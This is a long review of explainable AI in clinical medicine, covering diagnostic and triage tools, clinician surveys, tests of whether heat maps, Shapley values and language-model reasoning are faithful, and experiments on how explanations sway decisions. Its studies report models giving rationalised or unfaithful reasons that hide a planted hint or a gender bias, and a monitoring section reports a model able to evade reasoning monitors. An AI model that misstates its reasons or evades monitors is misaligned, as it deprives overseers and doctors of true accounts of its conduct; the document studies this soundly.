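She doesn't have to rely on the heat map, because she can test the patient's memory, order a different kind of scan or see whether he gets worse over the next few months. It would probably help her more to know how often the network misclassifies normal ageing as very mild dementia, and how often it does the reverse. She can also pass those figures on to the patient, which she can't do with a heat map.

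### Adult ADHD

The ADHD tool has a much better explanation. Adults in the UK have waited one to three years for an assessment because there are too few senior psychiatrists, so researchers built a tool to separate straightforward cases from complex ones. It combines a decision tree with a model that applies if-then rules taken from national guidelines and interviews with one experienced clinician. The decision tree learned from past patients' questionnaires and interviews, and was correct about 85% of the time on its own.

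For example, the rules answer "yes" if a patient scores above the threshold on a standard diagnostic interview called DIVA, and "no" if she scores below it. But a higher-priority rule sends her to an expert if she has a high score and also shows several signs of overlapping conditions, such as bipolar disorder, anxiety or substance abuse. The combined tool gives a definite answer only when both models agree on it. Otherwise it refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. In clinic tests, its accuracy was 95% and 93.6%.

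Hildt points out that adding the explainable part raised accuracy here, whereas explainability is usually assumed to lower it. Some of the gain probably comes from letting the tool skip difficult cases, which a model that must answer yes or no cannot do. It is unclear whether the tool is more accurate than the clinicians it would assist.

The junior clinician or specialist nurse who sees the straightforward patients needs the explanation most. It lets her see which scores led to the result, compare them with what the patient told her, and explain to the patient why he did or didn't get the diagnosis. A senior psychiatrist mainly needs to know why the tool referred a patient to her.

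However, the explanation covers only what the tool considered, which excludes posture, facial expression and way of life. An experienced psychiatrist might learn a lot from these. A patient whom the tool wrongly classes as straightforward may never see anyone senior enough to notice the mistake, and a tidy list of scores could make it harder to spot. Doctors can revise an ADHD diagnosis later, so this risk doesn't rule the tool out, but it suggests that a senior psychiatrist should regularly reassess a sample of the patients whom the tool called straightforward.

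### Moral decisions

Hildt's last case is a program that recommends whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment in cases difficult enough for a hospital ethics committee. Its developers present it as a proof of concept, not a tool for hospitals to use. They built a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of named factors joined by weighted connections, with 21 factors and 54 connections, and trained it on 69 published cases.

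A user enters facts, such as the patient's age, the treatment's likely effects and whether the patient left written instructions. The user also enters the patient's preferences, such as how much she values a longer life over a better one. The network combines these with the usual principles of medical ethics, except justice, which the developers left out to avoid building in political and economic assumptions. It produces a number from 0 to 1, and the developers count 0.5 or more as support for the treatment. The user can see how strongly each factor counted.

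The program made the same recommendation as the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. These figures can't be read as accuracy rates, because ethicists disagree and there is usually no objectively correct answer to compare with. The Validation View, which holds that good test results can justify using an opaque system, is therefore of little help here. People can come to trust a network that detects cardiac arrests because of its results, but they can only judge a moral recommendation by the reasons for it. Hildt concludes that a verdict of "morally right" or "morally wrong" without an explanation would be unacceptable.

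The program's reasons are not very informative, though. In one case, the patient's best interest had an activation of almost 1, autonomy about 0.2 and doing good about 0.1. A family could read these numbers and still not know what the developers meant by "best interest", or why it counted so much more than autonomy. The program also learned from past committees working within a Western tradition, so it might keep applying old opinions and, for example, give too little weight to relatives' views.

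Hildt's best objection is practical. A doctor would need a long and careful conversation with a patient to enter her values properly, and after that they would hardly need the program. This is convincing for patients who can speak for themselves, but less so for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. In that case, though, the program would also have very little information to use.

### Intensive care

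Intensive care doctors often make serious decisions when nobody can be sure of the right answer, even afterwards. Researchers in Toronto studied how doctors might use AI for these decisions by interviewing ten physicians, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine learning specialist, most of them from one children's hospital. The interviews typically took two hours and all dealt with the same invented patient. She was four months old, had trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, and was on a ventilator after heart surgery. The participants had to decide whether to take out her breathing tube.

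They first made their own plan. The researchers then showed them a simulated model's prediction that removing the baby's tube had a 60% chance of success, meaning that the baby would not need it again within 48 hours. They then saw seven displays about the model and its prediction, two of which were designed to contradict each other.

Nearly all participants decided to leave the tube in. Most accepted the prediction but thought they could do more to prepare the baby first. They also pointed out that a 60% chance means different things for different children. If the parents and doctors have agreed not to put a tube back in, a failed attempt could end in the child's death, whereas for another child it might only be a setback. A doctor could not learn which of these situations she is in from an explanation of the model.

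The researchers used the interviews to write an ethical framework for making decisions with a model's help. It asks clinicians to consider:

- the medical evidence about the condition
- the circumstances of the patient, the family and the unit
- how the evidence applies to this patient
- how developers built and tested the model
- whether the model uses the right medical information
- how much of the patient's situation the model takes into account.

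Clinicians then weigh the benefits and risks for the patient in light of the goals her parents set for her care. The framework requires neither an explainable model nor a perfect one. This fits what the participants said they wanted. They asked most consistently how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. They all wanted to know what data it used and roughly how it worked. Nearly all were also interested in how it had reached this particular prediction. Many seemed merely curious, but a few refused to accept a black box.

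The displays often misled participants. One showed which features mattered most without making clear whether they raised the chance of success or failure, so participants chose whichever reading fitted their own medical knowledge. Many did not notice that two displays disagreed about how much trisomy 18 added to the baby's risk. When they learned of the disagreement, some of them assumed the model must have some basis for it. Others trusted their own knowledge and rejected the false explanation. Neither years of experience nor knowledge of machine learning clearly predicted how a participant would respond.

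Several participants worried that a model could learn from self-fulfilling predictions, and the displays could not settle whether it had. Doctors have sometimes withdrawn treatment because they expected a patient to do badly, which made the prediction come true. If they did this to children with trisomy 18, a model trained on their records would be too pessimistic about such children. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, a doctor could recognise this only if she knew how hospitals had treated those patients.

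The evidence for the framework is still limited. The participants discussed one patient and one model, both hypothetical, and the main hospital has an unusually strong ethics culture. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors who follow the framework make better decisions. The framework is also long, so a doctor is unlikely to go through all six points at the bedside unless she already knows them well.

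### Where no clinician reviews the output

In all these cases, a trained person reads the output. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine systems in sub-Saharan Africa whose output may take effect without this step. They define an autonomous diagnostic agent as a system that analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input and produces a result for someone to act on, with no human review required first. Their definition describes autonomy rather than agency, since software that reads only one kind of X-ray can meet it.

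The clearest example is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania. A program called CAD4TB looks for signs of the disease on chest X-rays, and health services use such programs mainly because they have too few radiologists. An early Tanzanian study measured an area under the curve of 0.84, which means that, given one person with tuberculosis and one without, the program would rate the first as more suspicious 84% of the time. As with the retinal screener, a missed case is harder to catch than a false alarm, and here the untreated patient may also infect other people.

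In Zambia, researchers showed that AI could detect diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis well enough to be clinically useful. According to Brown and Yamoah, clinics then began using the eye system, but neither the studies nor the documents about its use address whether patients knew about the AI or could ask for a human opinion. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise users on whether to seek care. For some users, a chatbot may be the main source of such advice, and they may not realise that it comes from an AI.

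These patients first need to know that software is assessing them. Brown and Yamoah want a health worker or a notice on the phone to tell them this in plain words, in their own language, and to mention that they can ask for a human review. The explanation should then suit whoever receives it. Clinicians should get details of the training data, the system's known limits and its performance on local patients. Patients should get a simple account of what the system found and why, rather than a heat map, which would be no use to most of them.

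Telling people about the software takes little effort, and there is no good argument against it. Brown and Yamoah's other main demand, that every system have an override, is harder to meet. An override lets a patient or clinician have a person review the output before it takes effect. A clinic that uses the software because it has no radiologist may be unable to provide this. It could send disputed X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere, or offer a laboratory test, which would probably be a better check than a second look at the same image. But if the clinic can do neither, strictly requiring an override might leave its patients with no screening. Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether overrides are practical in such places.

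They also interviewed no patients. They show fairly convincingly that the national AI strategies of Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana don't guarantee disclosure or human review, but provide much weaker evidence about what nurses and health workers tell people, which may be more than the documents require.

### What health workers say they want

In *Situativität, Funktionalität und Vertrauen*, Marquardt, Graf and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people in German healthcare when they would want an AI system to explain itself. About half were doctors, and the rest included a nurse, a practice assistant and two patient representatives. In interviews averaging 57 minutes, the participants imagined two settings about ten years in the future: an orthopaedic practice where AI helped with diagnosis, and a rehabilitation clinic where it collected patients' answers and drafted discharge letters.

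The orthopaedic setting had three versions. In the first, the AI only marked abnormalities on images. In the second, it gave a diagnosis with 95% accuracy and no explanation. In the third, it was 80% accurate but explained its diagnosis aloud and showed comparable findings on request.

Most of the clinicians did not want explanations from the AI during a consultation. One compared this to a colleague butting in, and others thought it might unsettle the patient or make the doctor look incompetent. Participants also thought the AI lacked the empathy to explain a serious diagnosis to a patient, although it might usefully pass on textbook knowledge. They were much keener on explanations away from the patient, when they wanted to know why the system had suggested a diagnosis and how uncertain it was. Some also wanted to see the underlying data.

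They expected to need less explanation over time. A dermatologist said she would check a new system closely for the first six months, as she would a junior doctor, and after that only for serious diagnoses. Certification by a medical society could also reduce the need for explanation. Hildt likewise expects the need to fall once a tool has proved reliable, at least for low-risk uses, provided someone keeps monitoring it. This is sensible as long as the patients and the software stay the same. If either changes, the checks from the first six months are little evidence that the system is still reliable.

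The practice assistant preferred a black box because it would raise fewer questions and she would not have to make a decision herself. The nurse objected to taking responsibility for diagnoses without a doctor's training or pay. Their answers suggest a difficulty with using AI to shift work to less specialised staff, as the ADHD tool does, because an explanation is only useful to someone who knows enough to judge it and has the authority to act on that judgement.

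The interviews cannot show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, because the versions differed in accuracy, format and explanation at once. A participant who liked the third version may just have liked talking to it.

In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed dental professionals, lawyers, forensic physicians and a mixed group of healthcare administrators and patient representatives in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026. They analysed 287 of the 304 questionnaires they received, and just over half of those 287 came from dental professionals.

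| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning | 87.8% |
| Want developers to test AI on diverse patients before authorisation | 91.3% |
| Want legal audits of algorithms | 90.8% |
| Want a legal duty to tell patients when AI contributes to treatment decisions | 84.3% |
| Support AI triage in public dental services | 76.3% |
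| Would avoid AI if liability were unclear | 74.0% |
| Know AI-based healthcare devices | 47.4% |
| Know of the EU AI Act | 32.8% |
| Have attended a course or conference on AI | 25.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly on whether they would trust unverifiable reasoning, or on how important they thought explanations were. They disagreed more about responsibility. When asked who is responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4% of respondents named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution (they could give more than one answer). Lawyers named the institution more than twice as often as dental professionals did (45.7% against 20.1%). More lawyers than dental professionals also supported requiring dentists to obtain a certificate before using AI (78.9% against 52.3%).

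The 87.8% figure does not show that dentists want heat maps, or that they would choose an interpretable model over a more accurate opaque one. Respondents could agree that they should be able to verify a machine's reasoning without having to accept a less accurate system in return. It is also unclear what they would count as verification, since a dentist can often check a suspected cavity by examining the tooth, without knowing how the software found it.

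The survey is also not representative of Romanian dentists in general. Mihut and colleagues chose whom to approach instead of sampling at random, two thirds of the respondents came from the Bucharest area, and nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. Fewer than half of the respondents knew of any AI-based healthcare devices, so many were predicting how they would treat systems they knew little about.

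Mihut and colleagues caution that they recorded stated expectations, not behaviour with an actual system. The two could differ greatly. In Toronto, people who said they wanted to understand the model overlooked a contradiction in what it showed them. A dentist could sincerely refuse to trust unverifiable advice and still, at the end of a busy day, accept a plausible explanation without checking it. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians some wrong outputs and recording what they do.

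Preferences are an even poorer guide to safety. Clinicians may like an explanation that leads them to worse decisions, or distrust an accurate system that would have saved some of their patients. These studies also include few patients. Patients may care less about a model's reasoning than about its error rate or whether a doctor will still see them.

### What people say about agentic AI

When a system plans and carries out several steps, people want to know what it did as well as why. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants mostly described what they expected from such systems, not what they had experienced.

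They were fairly willing to let an AI system handle appointments, documentation and coordination, but more worried about its use in clinical work that involves risk, uncertainty or professional judgement. One nurse liked the idea of a system coordinating the next steps, but said she would still want to know what it had done and changed, especially if this affected the patient. A log of the system's steps would show her this information.

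Both professions expected to remain responsible for what the system did, so they would have to check its work. Several thought this checking would use up part of the time the system saved. Mache and colleagues call the extra work "second-order workload", and too much explanation could add to it. If a system moves 40 appointments overnight, a nurse won't read 40 justifications in the morning, but she might read a list of the three changes that delay someone's treatment.

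Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025. They found no shared definition of "agentic AI", and its meaning varied with people's discipline and job. Mache and colleagues gave everyone in their German interviews a working definition at the start, so those interviews can't show whether clinicians there would have agreed on one. Because of this confusion, a hospital might think it is buying a chatbot that looks up guidelines when the vendor means a program that can place orders, and the hospital then probably won't ask for the log it needs.

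Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also conclude that agentic systems in healthcare operate under "near-total human oversight", because safety, regulation and liability make autonomous clinical reasoning infeasible when the stakes are high. This conclusion would not hold for all clinical AI, since the retinal screener IDx-DR and the tuberculosis programs can already work without a doctor reading the images.

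Distinguishing agency from autonomy largely resolves the conflict. The screener does one small task alone, whereas the American interviews were about systems meant to plan and carry out many steps. It is quite plausible that hospitals let narrow systems act alone but keep a human in the loop for broader ones, since a narrow task is much easier to test.

Twenty interviews are still weak evidence about what hospitals use. The researchers found some participants through other participants' referrals and list only two of the 20 as clinical end users. The interviewees could describe the systems they had come across, but they could easily have missed others. Counting approved products, and the hospitals and clinics that let them act without review, would be a better way to measure how much autonomy clinical AI already has.

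## Technical tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Most of the Romanian respondents would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. An explanation helps them verify that reasoning only if the explanation is faithful to what determined the output. Doctors cannot judge this just by reading the explanation, so researchers have to change the model or its input and check whether the explanation still fits what the model does.

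### Heat maps and LIME

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Some programs calculate how much the output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the output falls. The two kinds of map can differ even if both programs work correctly. If a network gives a probability close to 100% that a lung scan shows a tumour, slightly brightening a pixel may make no difference, while covering the whole tumour changes the result completely.

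LIME, which produced the maps in the Alzheimer's study, covers many patches at once. Rahman, Shad and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction with XAI in various Neural Network Models*, describe how it works. Their undergraduate thesis seems to report the same experiment that Hildt discusses. In outline, the software takes these steps:

1. It divides the scan into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
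2. It makes many copies of the scan and turns a random selection of patches grey in each.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the output.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the output from which patches are still visible, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. It colours the patches that count most in the formula.

The map therefore describes the simple formula, which approximates the network only for images similar to this one. Even a rough approximation can expose a serious fault. Hildt mentions a well-known case in which a post hoc explanation showed that a program told huskies from wolves largely by the snow in the background.

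Hildt also says that LIME's results indicate correlations, not causes. This is true for the causes of the disease, since a region that affects the network's output may have no role in Alzheimer's. But LIME alters the scan, so it gives some approximate evidence of what changes the network's output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among the features that went into it, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from two signs:

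| High lactate | Fast heart rate | Model's estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.3 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | 0.7 |

A patient with both signs gets a risk of 0.7, which is 0.6 higher than with neither. To divide this rise between the signs, the software adds them in each possible order and averages each sign's effect. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding it after heart rate raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.7. Lactate's Shapley value is therefore the average of 0.2 and 0.5, which is 0.35. Heart rate adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25, and the two values sum to the full rise of 0.6.

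These values don't show that half of the rise appears only when the patient has both signs, which a doctor might want to know. Lactate alone adds 0.2 and heart rate alone adds 0.1, and the Shapley rule splits the remaining 0.3 equally between them. A model in which lactate always added 0.35 and heart rate always added 0.25 would get the same explanation for this patient.

The values also don't show that lowering the patient's heart rate would lower her risk. If a doctor gave her a drug to slow her heart, the model's estimate would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 that the explanation assigns to heart rate. But her infection would be just as bad, because a fast heart rate is a sign of sepsis and slowing it doesn't treat the infection. The drug could even harm her if the fast heartbeat was keeping up her blood pressure. Only evidence about the treatment, ideally from a trial,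 can show what it would do to her.

The calculation is harder for real models. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a way to leave out a feature that every patient has, such as blood pressure. It often fills in values from other patients, which can produce combinations that no living person would have. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for these impossible combinations.

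### Similar cases and written reasons

Some systems explain a result by showing similar past patients. A network converts each scan into a list of numbers, and the software finds the stored scans with the closest lists and displays them with their diagnoses. A doctor can examine these scans herself, but she may not see why the network treats them as similar. For example, it may have matched them because they came from the same scanner.

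Whether the retrieved cases are a faithful explanation depends on how the model uses them. Hildt lists k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new patient by the diagnoses of the most similar past patients, among the methods that are explainable by design. Those past patients are the reason for the output. If a separate network makes the classification and the software looks up similar patients afterwards, the retrieved cases are only a post hoc explanation.

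A language model gives its reasons as text, which it produces a word or part of a word at a time. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not, because the model still has the original question to work from. Reasons it writes after the answer can't have influenced that answer.

### Four tests of faithfulness

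*Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) reviews 198 studies published up to October 2022. Most used methods, such as LIME, that work on any type of model. The review distinguishes between two qualities of a good explanation, fidelity (how well the explanation approximates the model's prediction) and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations). According to the review, the explanations closest to the model are often hard for people to follow.

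One test of a heat map is to replace the network's learned numbers with random ones. This erases what the network learned about disease, so a faithful map should change drastically. If the map still outlines the same organ, it was probably tracing edges in the picture rather than showing what the network had learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a map could change and still be wrong.

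Researchers can also test an explanation by deleting the features it marks as important. They grey out the marked regions in one copy of a scan and random regions of the same size in another, then compare how far the model's output falls. If the explanation is true to the model, the output should fall further when the marked regions are removed. But a scan with grey patches is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the output may change just because the image is unusual.

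A simpler check is to run the explanation method again on the same scan. LIME greys out patches at random, so two runs can mark different regions, and a doctor shouldn't rely on a region that appears in only one of them. Stable maps can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

The fourth test is to compare explanations from different methods or different networks, as in the Alzheimer's study. Rahman and colleagues used 6,400 brain scans from 2,600 patients and tested the networks on 1,279 of the scans. VGG16 classified 86.8% of the test scans correctly, ResNet-50 82.6% and Inception v3 82.0%. The thesis shows a LIME picture for each network and each grade of dementia, but gives no measure of how much the marked regions overlap.

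Running LIME several times on the same scan and network would show how much of the difference between the networks' maps could come from LIME itself. If the repeated maps agreed, greying out the marked regions would show whether each network depended on them.

The networks also differed in quality more than their accuracy suggests. Rahman and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a network finds with the share of its positive results that are right. On the validation scans, VGG16 scored 0.75 out of 1 and Inception v3 only 0.58. If a poor network relies on the wrong regions, a faithful map should mark them. A map that looks medically odd may therefore be the most useful one, because it shows the developer that something is wrong.

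### Whether a language model's reasons determine its answer

Researchers can test written reasons in much the same way, by removing a fact that the model cites and asking again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to set out its reasoning in at most five steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

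Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the models often rationalised answers they would have given anyway. They add that, after the removals, wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the 8 questions out of 100 that it got wrong, and each model's overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

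Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. They asked each model which clinical concepts its answer relied on, then removed those concepts from the question one by one. The answer changed 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 81% of questions but shared under 9% of their cited concepts, so two models can agree on an answer but give different stated reasons.

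Neither study shows that all the other reasons were false. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray, a model could use all three and still diagnose pneumonia after researchers remove any one of them. Easy questions probably contain more of these overlapping clues, which could be why correct answers did worse on the test.

Chance may also affect the figures. The models in Bolla and colleagues' study sometimes changed their answers when an identical question was repeated, and the test counts any change as evidence that the missing concept mattered. An uncertain model will change its answer more often and be wrong more often, so these random changes could look like faithfulness.

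*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that better accounts for random variation in a model's answers. A second language model rewrites a question with one fact changed or removed. The researchers then ask the original model the question repeatedly and measure how much the probabilities of its answers shift. Finally, they calculate the correlation between each fact's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it. A high correlation means that the explanations mostly cite the facts that affect the answers and leave out those that don't. The method can detect a fact's effect even when it makes an answer only a little less likely, but it depends on the second model changing nothing else in the question.

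Matton and colleagues open with a non-medical example, in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender. On medical questions, the researchers also found misleading claims in the explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which evidence had influenced their answers. All three models are now old.

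Tests give clearer evidence when researchers add a misleading cue to the question, because they then know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | almost never |
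| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 69 points | 80% | about half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | almost never |

Not every cue misled the models. When given three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, they wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% or 2% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title says that chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This could be true if the hint only led the model to look for evidence in favour of one option, and that evidence determined the answer. But the doctor still wouldn't know the most important fact, which is that the hint had directed the search. In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, and a model that repeated it with new medical reasons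 would look like an independent second opinion.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered facts instead of deleting them. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, with changes such as reversing the severity of a condition, negating a symptom or swapping the patient's age or sex. In the 11 open models, 72.9% of these changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer and its reasoning still discussed the acute form.

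Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. The test would also miss any case where a model took account of a change but treated it as irrelevant without writing this down.

The study's other two tests avoid that problem. Xu and colleagues cut short the written reasoning, deleted steps or replaced important words, then had each model continue from the altered version. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. They also asked nine open models to answer without writing any steps, and the typical model did about as well as it had with them. The steps therefore seem to have contributed little to the answers.

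Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", which they consider a weaker criticism than "unfaithful". Decorative reasoning does not determine the answer, but it could still help a doctor check the answer. Unfaithful reasoning also misdescribes what did determine the answer.

All of these tests of medical reasoning used multiple-choice questions, where a model may recognise the right option without working through steps. Many of the open models in Xu's study were also small and performed poorly, with accuracy as low as 24%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the Afolabi study as the closest thing so far to a solution, but says medicine still lacks a version for free-text answers and for cases that develop over time. A model might rely more on its written steps in a long, uncertain case. Bolla and colleagues did find that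 cited concepts mattered more on harder questions, though the hardest group had only 23 questions.

For now, it is safest to read a language model's reasons as claims about the patient, which a doctor can check against the notes and guidelines. If the model's reasons include kidney failure, a blood test will show whether the patient has it, but not whether the model used that information to reach its answer.

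### Reading a model's reasoning to monitor it

Developers also rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another program, checks the reasoning for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In its September 2026 safety overview for the language model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how far the reasoning can be monitored, compared with previous models.

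OpenAI notes that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no evidence that the model hid its reasoning in unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal.

A hospital that has tested one model's written reasoning can't assume the next version's will be equally informative. This is another reason to keep a separate log of what an agent does.

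### Interpretable models and the cost in accuracy

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful. For example, the complete rule of the sepsis model with two signs is to start at 0.1, add 0.2 for high lactate, add 0.1 for a fast heart rate, and add another 0.3 if the patient has both. A doctor who reads this rule can see the added effect of having both signs, which the Shapley values didn't show.

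A faithful explanation can still be a bad one. Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN based their explanations on recorded steps of their inferences. Yet according to Prentzas and colleagues, most such systems failed to win over practitioners because their explanations were not acceptable. An interpretable model can also contain a plainly wrong rule, like the one about asthma in the pneumonia model, but someone inspecting the model can find it.

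Prentzas and colleagues report that newer interpretable models perform well, although decision trees have often predicted less well than deep neural networks. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to interpretable models. One of the newer models, GA²M, adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. Developers can draw each curve, so doctors can see, for example, how the predicted risk rises with age.

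The advantage of complex models is also less consistent than the objection implies. Baydili and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models have not consistently outperformed well-specified statistical ones, particularly in studies with small samples, inadequate validation or a high risk of bias. This doesn't prove that an interpretable model is always as good. A statistical model is well-specified only if somebody has chosen the right variables and form, which can take a lot of work, and a large statistical model may also be hard to interpret.

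The accuracy lost by giving up neural networks probably depends on the data, with more lost in reading scans than in predicting deaths from pneumonia. A points score can work well with blood tests and ages because each number already means something to a doctor, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. Baydili and colleagues explain that deep learning made the most difference for images and physiological signals, where the relevant patterns are often spread across the whole input.

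Combining the two approaches can reduce the loss. Prentzas and colleagues describe a hybrid system that predicts strokes from clinical features and the texture of plaques in ultrasound images of the carotid arteries. Each prediction comes with the reasons for it and an explanation of why they outweigh the reasons against it. A doctor can assess that argument but still has to trust the software's measurement of the texture.

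Developers can also train a simple model to copy a complex one, a technique called distillation. If a hospital uses the simple model to make predictions, that model's rules are the actual reasons for them. But if the hospital keeps using the complex model and shows doctors the simple model's rules, those rules are a post hoc explanation and need the same tests as LIME.

Hildt argues that the ADHD tool should be compared with current practice rather than a hypothetical black box. That comparison is right when a hospital is deciding whether to use AI at all. If the hospital can already choose between an opaque system and an interpretable one, it should test both on the same patients from its own clinics, with enough patients to distinguish a real difference in accuracy from chance. It should count the opaque system's explanations as an advantage only if they have passed their own tests.

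## Experiments on how explanations and human review change decisions

Researchers have tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, as Lim and colleagues expect, or mislead doctors, as Ghassemi and colleagues fear. In these experiments, they give participants advice from an AI system, make sure some of it is wrong, and record the participants' decisions. A useful explanation leads to appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, whereas a merely persuasive one makes them follow both more often. Measuring average accuracy isn't enough to distinguish the two, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average.

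If one group gets AI advice with explanations and another gets no AI, the difference between their decisions shows the combined effect of the advice and the explanations. To measure the effect of the explanations alone, researchers need a group that gets the same advice without them.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of presenting AI advice on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Ghassemi co-authored the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. (This is not the Xu who studied decorative reasoning.)

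The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of moles, with and without the AI's help. Half of the photographs showed dark skin. The AI was wrong about two of the 12, which is close to its real error rate. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw a heat map, three similar images, or a few lines of text generated by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

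The researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to give the reasons. Because GPT-4V hadn't made the diagnosis, its text could not be a faithful explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident.

The table shows how many percentage points each display added to or took from the participants' accuracy, compared with having no AI.

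| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice hurt participants' decisions more than right advice helped them, whichever display they saw. The advice still helped overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. The displays that helped most when the advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made participants follow the AI more without helping them judge its advice.

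There is some evidence, though not strong, that written text is worse in this respect than a bare answer. The text's extra benefit when the AI was right and its extra harm when the AI was wrong are not statistically significant separately, but they are when combined (p = 0.032). This means that participants' accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right when they had read the text.

Participants also had trouble telling good text from bad. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, text that the dermatologists rated poorly still raised accuracy about 11 points more than a poor heat map did, and about 9 points more than poorly chosen similar images. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its text explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Irregular shape is a warning sign of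 melanoma, so a lay person had no obvious reason to doubt the answer. Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, almost entirely because participants got better at recognising harmless moles. Their accuracy on these rose by 11 percentage points, while their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tool with this effect would spare people unnecessary visits to the doctor but would probably not lead many more of them to get a melanoma treated.

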